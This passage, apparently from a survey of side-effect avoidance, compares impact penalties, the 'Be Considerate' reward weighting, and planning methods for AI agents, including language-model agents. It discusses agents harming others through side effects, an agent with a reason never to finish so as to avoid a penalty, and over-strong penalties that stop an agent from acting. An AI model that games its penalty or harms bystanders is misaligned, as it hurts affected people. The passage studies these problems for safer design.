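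*Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, brought this extension into reinforcement learning. Its first version appeared in June 2021, before the main planning paper, and Klassen and McIlraith worked on both, so the ideas didn't simply pass from planning to learning.

The agent in *Be Considerate* needs only a probability distribution over value functions, which give the reward that others could expect from each state. It doesn't need to know who else is present or what they can do. The goal-preserving compilation ignores the effect of a plan that makes another agent's route ten times as long, but the agent in *Be Considerate* takes this into account because a longer route lowers the reward the other agent can expect.

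One experiment involved two agents that each had to make a box in a factory with a single key. The second agent followed a fixed policy, and the first learned with a weight α on the second agent's reward:

| Weight α | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
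| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once the weight α exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if α exceeds 1. Even a very small weight therefore prevented most of the harm in this test.

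Giving a large weight to one agent can harm another. In another example, an agent puts a weight of 10 on the owner of a garden, who loses 20 whenever somebody walks through it. The agent loses 50 by building a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that gives no credit for making others better off than they were at the start, which is closer to avoiding side effects than to helping. However, an agent that is penalized for its effects on others only when it finishes may have a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from every state.

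### A test of an adapted impact penalty

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their learned penalty with a method adapted from relative reachability. They considered a direct comparison with the original method infeasible because it relies on assumptions that don't hold in their setting. The adapted method maximises r − βd with β = 0.8, but d comes from a model of side effects that the agent learned by asking a simulated person about random actions. It compares each action with doing nothing in the same state.

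This version did poorly with the learned model, no matter how many questions the agent asked, but much better with a perfect model. The weighted sum can therefore work in these problems if the penalties are accurate.

This may be because a weighted sum depends more on the size of the penalties. In the driving problem, slowing down for a puddle costs 1 and avoids a penalty of at least 5. If d is on the same scale as the penalty, the weighted sum favours slowing down only when the predicted penalty is above 1.25, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. An agent that puts the task first and has enough slack will slow down for any predicted penalty, however small. Underestimating penalties would then hurt the weighted sum more.

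The test can't show how well relative reachability works, because the adapted version doesn't measure reachability. The original method needs no feedback, but it would probably have failed here too, because the box robot's state includes its position and the type of surface but not the dirt. Pushing the box over the rug makes no state in the robot's model permanently unreachable, so there would be no lasting loss of reachability to penalise. A fair test would need a model that includes the dirt, and the learned penalty would then lose much of its advantage.

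### Criticism from each side

Planning researchers object mainly to the assumptions behind impact penalties. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues note that these methods depend on a state description that includes the damage. They also note that relative reachability is hard to apply beyond simple grid worlds, as its designers acknowledge. Because the penalties ignore people's preferences, they argue, the penalties may discourage good side effects as well as bad ones. Klassen and colleagues add the case of the tall robot that puts an object out of shorter agents' reach.

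Alignment researchers rarely criticise planning papers by name, but some of their arguments apply to planning methods. Krakovna and colleagues consider strict constraints too inflexible for a general method. They also doubt that penalties based on a predefined list of features will scale to complex environments, a fair objection to counting changed facts or locking features. But relative reachability also depends on how the designer describes the state, and Amodei and colleagues make the same point about distance measures. A spinning fan may count as constant or always changing, depending on the description.

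Lindner and colleagues give the most detailed criticism of impact penalties, though they still consider such penalties promising. In one of their examples, an agent running a chemical plant is penalized for the total mass of waste, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Counting changed facts has the same flaw, since the count doesn't reflect how harmful each change is.

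Side effects are also hard to penalize in environments where tiny causes have large effects. If moving around changes next month's weather, every action leads to a world very different from the baseline. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting, while a weak one may fail to prevent real damage. A classical planner avoids this problem only because its model leaves out the weather.

Lindner and colleagues argue that the weight of the penalty for side effects is hard to set. Suppose an agent does nothing when the weight is above 2.2 and does damage when it is below 2.1. Someone who lowers the weight in steps of 0.5 goes from 2.5 to 2.0 and skips the useful range between 2.1 and 2.2.

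Each field also has a remedy that the other could use. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact penalty could prompt the agent to ask a person for guidance instead of just discouraging the action, and they cite Zhang and colleagues' work on asking which features may change. Klassen and colleagues point to older planning research in which a program offers the user several different plans. A user who knows that pushing the box dirties the rug could then pick the other route, even if the model doesn't include dirt.

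### Planning methods in language-model agents

Some work applies parts of planning to agents based on language models. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trains models to reason about whether an action is applicable, what state it leads to and whether a plan is valid. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026), the agent's instructions are to predict how each action would change the state, check preconditions, and normally prefer a less risky action when the predicted risk is high. This resembles planning with a preference for fewer side effects, but it can only prevent harm that the agent predicts.

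Another option is to leave the planning to a separate program. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) explains that researchers turned to such methods because language models planned much worse as problems became more complex. The studies it cites are from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. If that program is a classical planner, a designer could in principle add the preserving compilations without retraining the language model, but someone would still have to supply a model of the actions and their effects.

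*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most research on risky tool use evaluates agents, for example by having a language model imitate real tools so that mistakes do no harm. The paper instead compares ways of training agents on examples of actions they must not take. None of the trained agents learned to ask the user which contact a new task referred to when this was unclear. The robot of Zhang and colleagues doesn't have to learn this, because its planning method determines when to ask.
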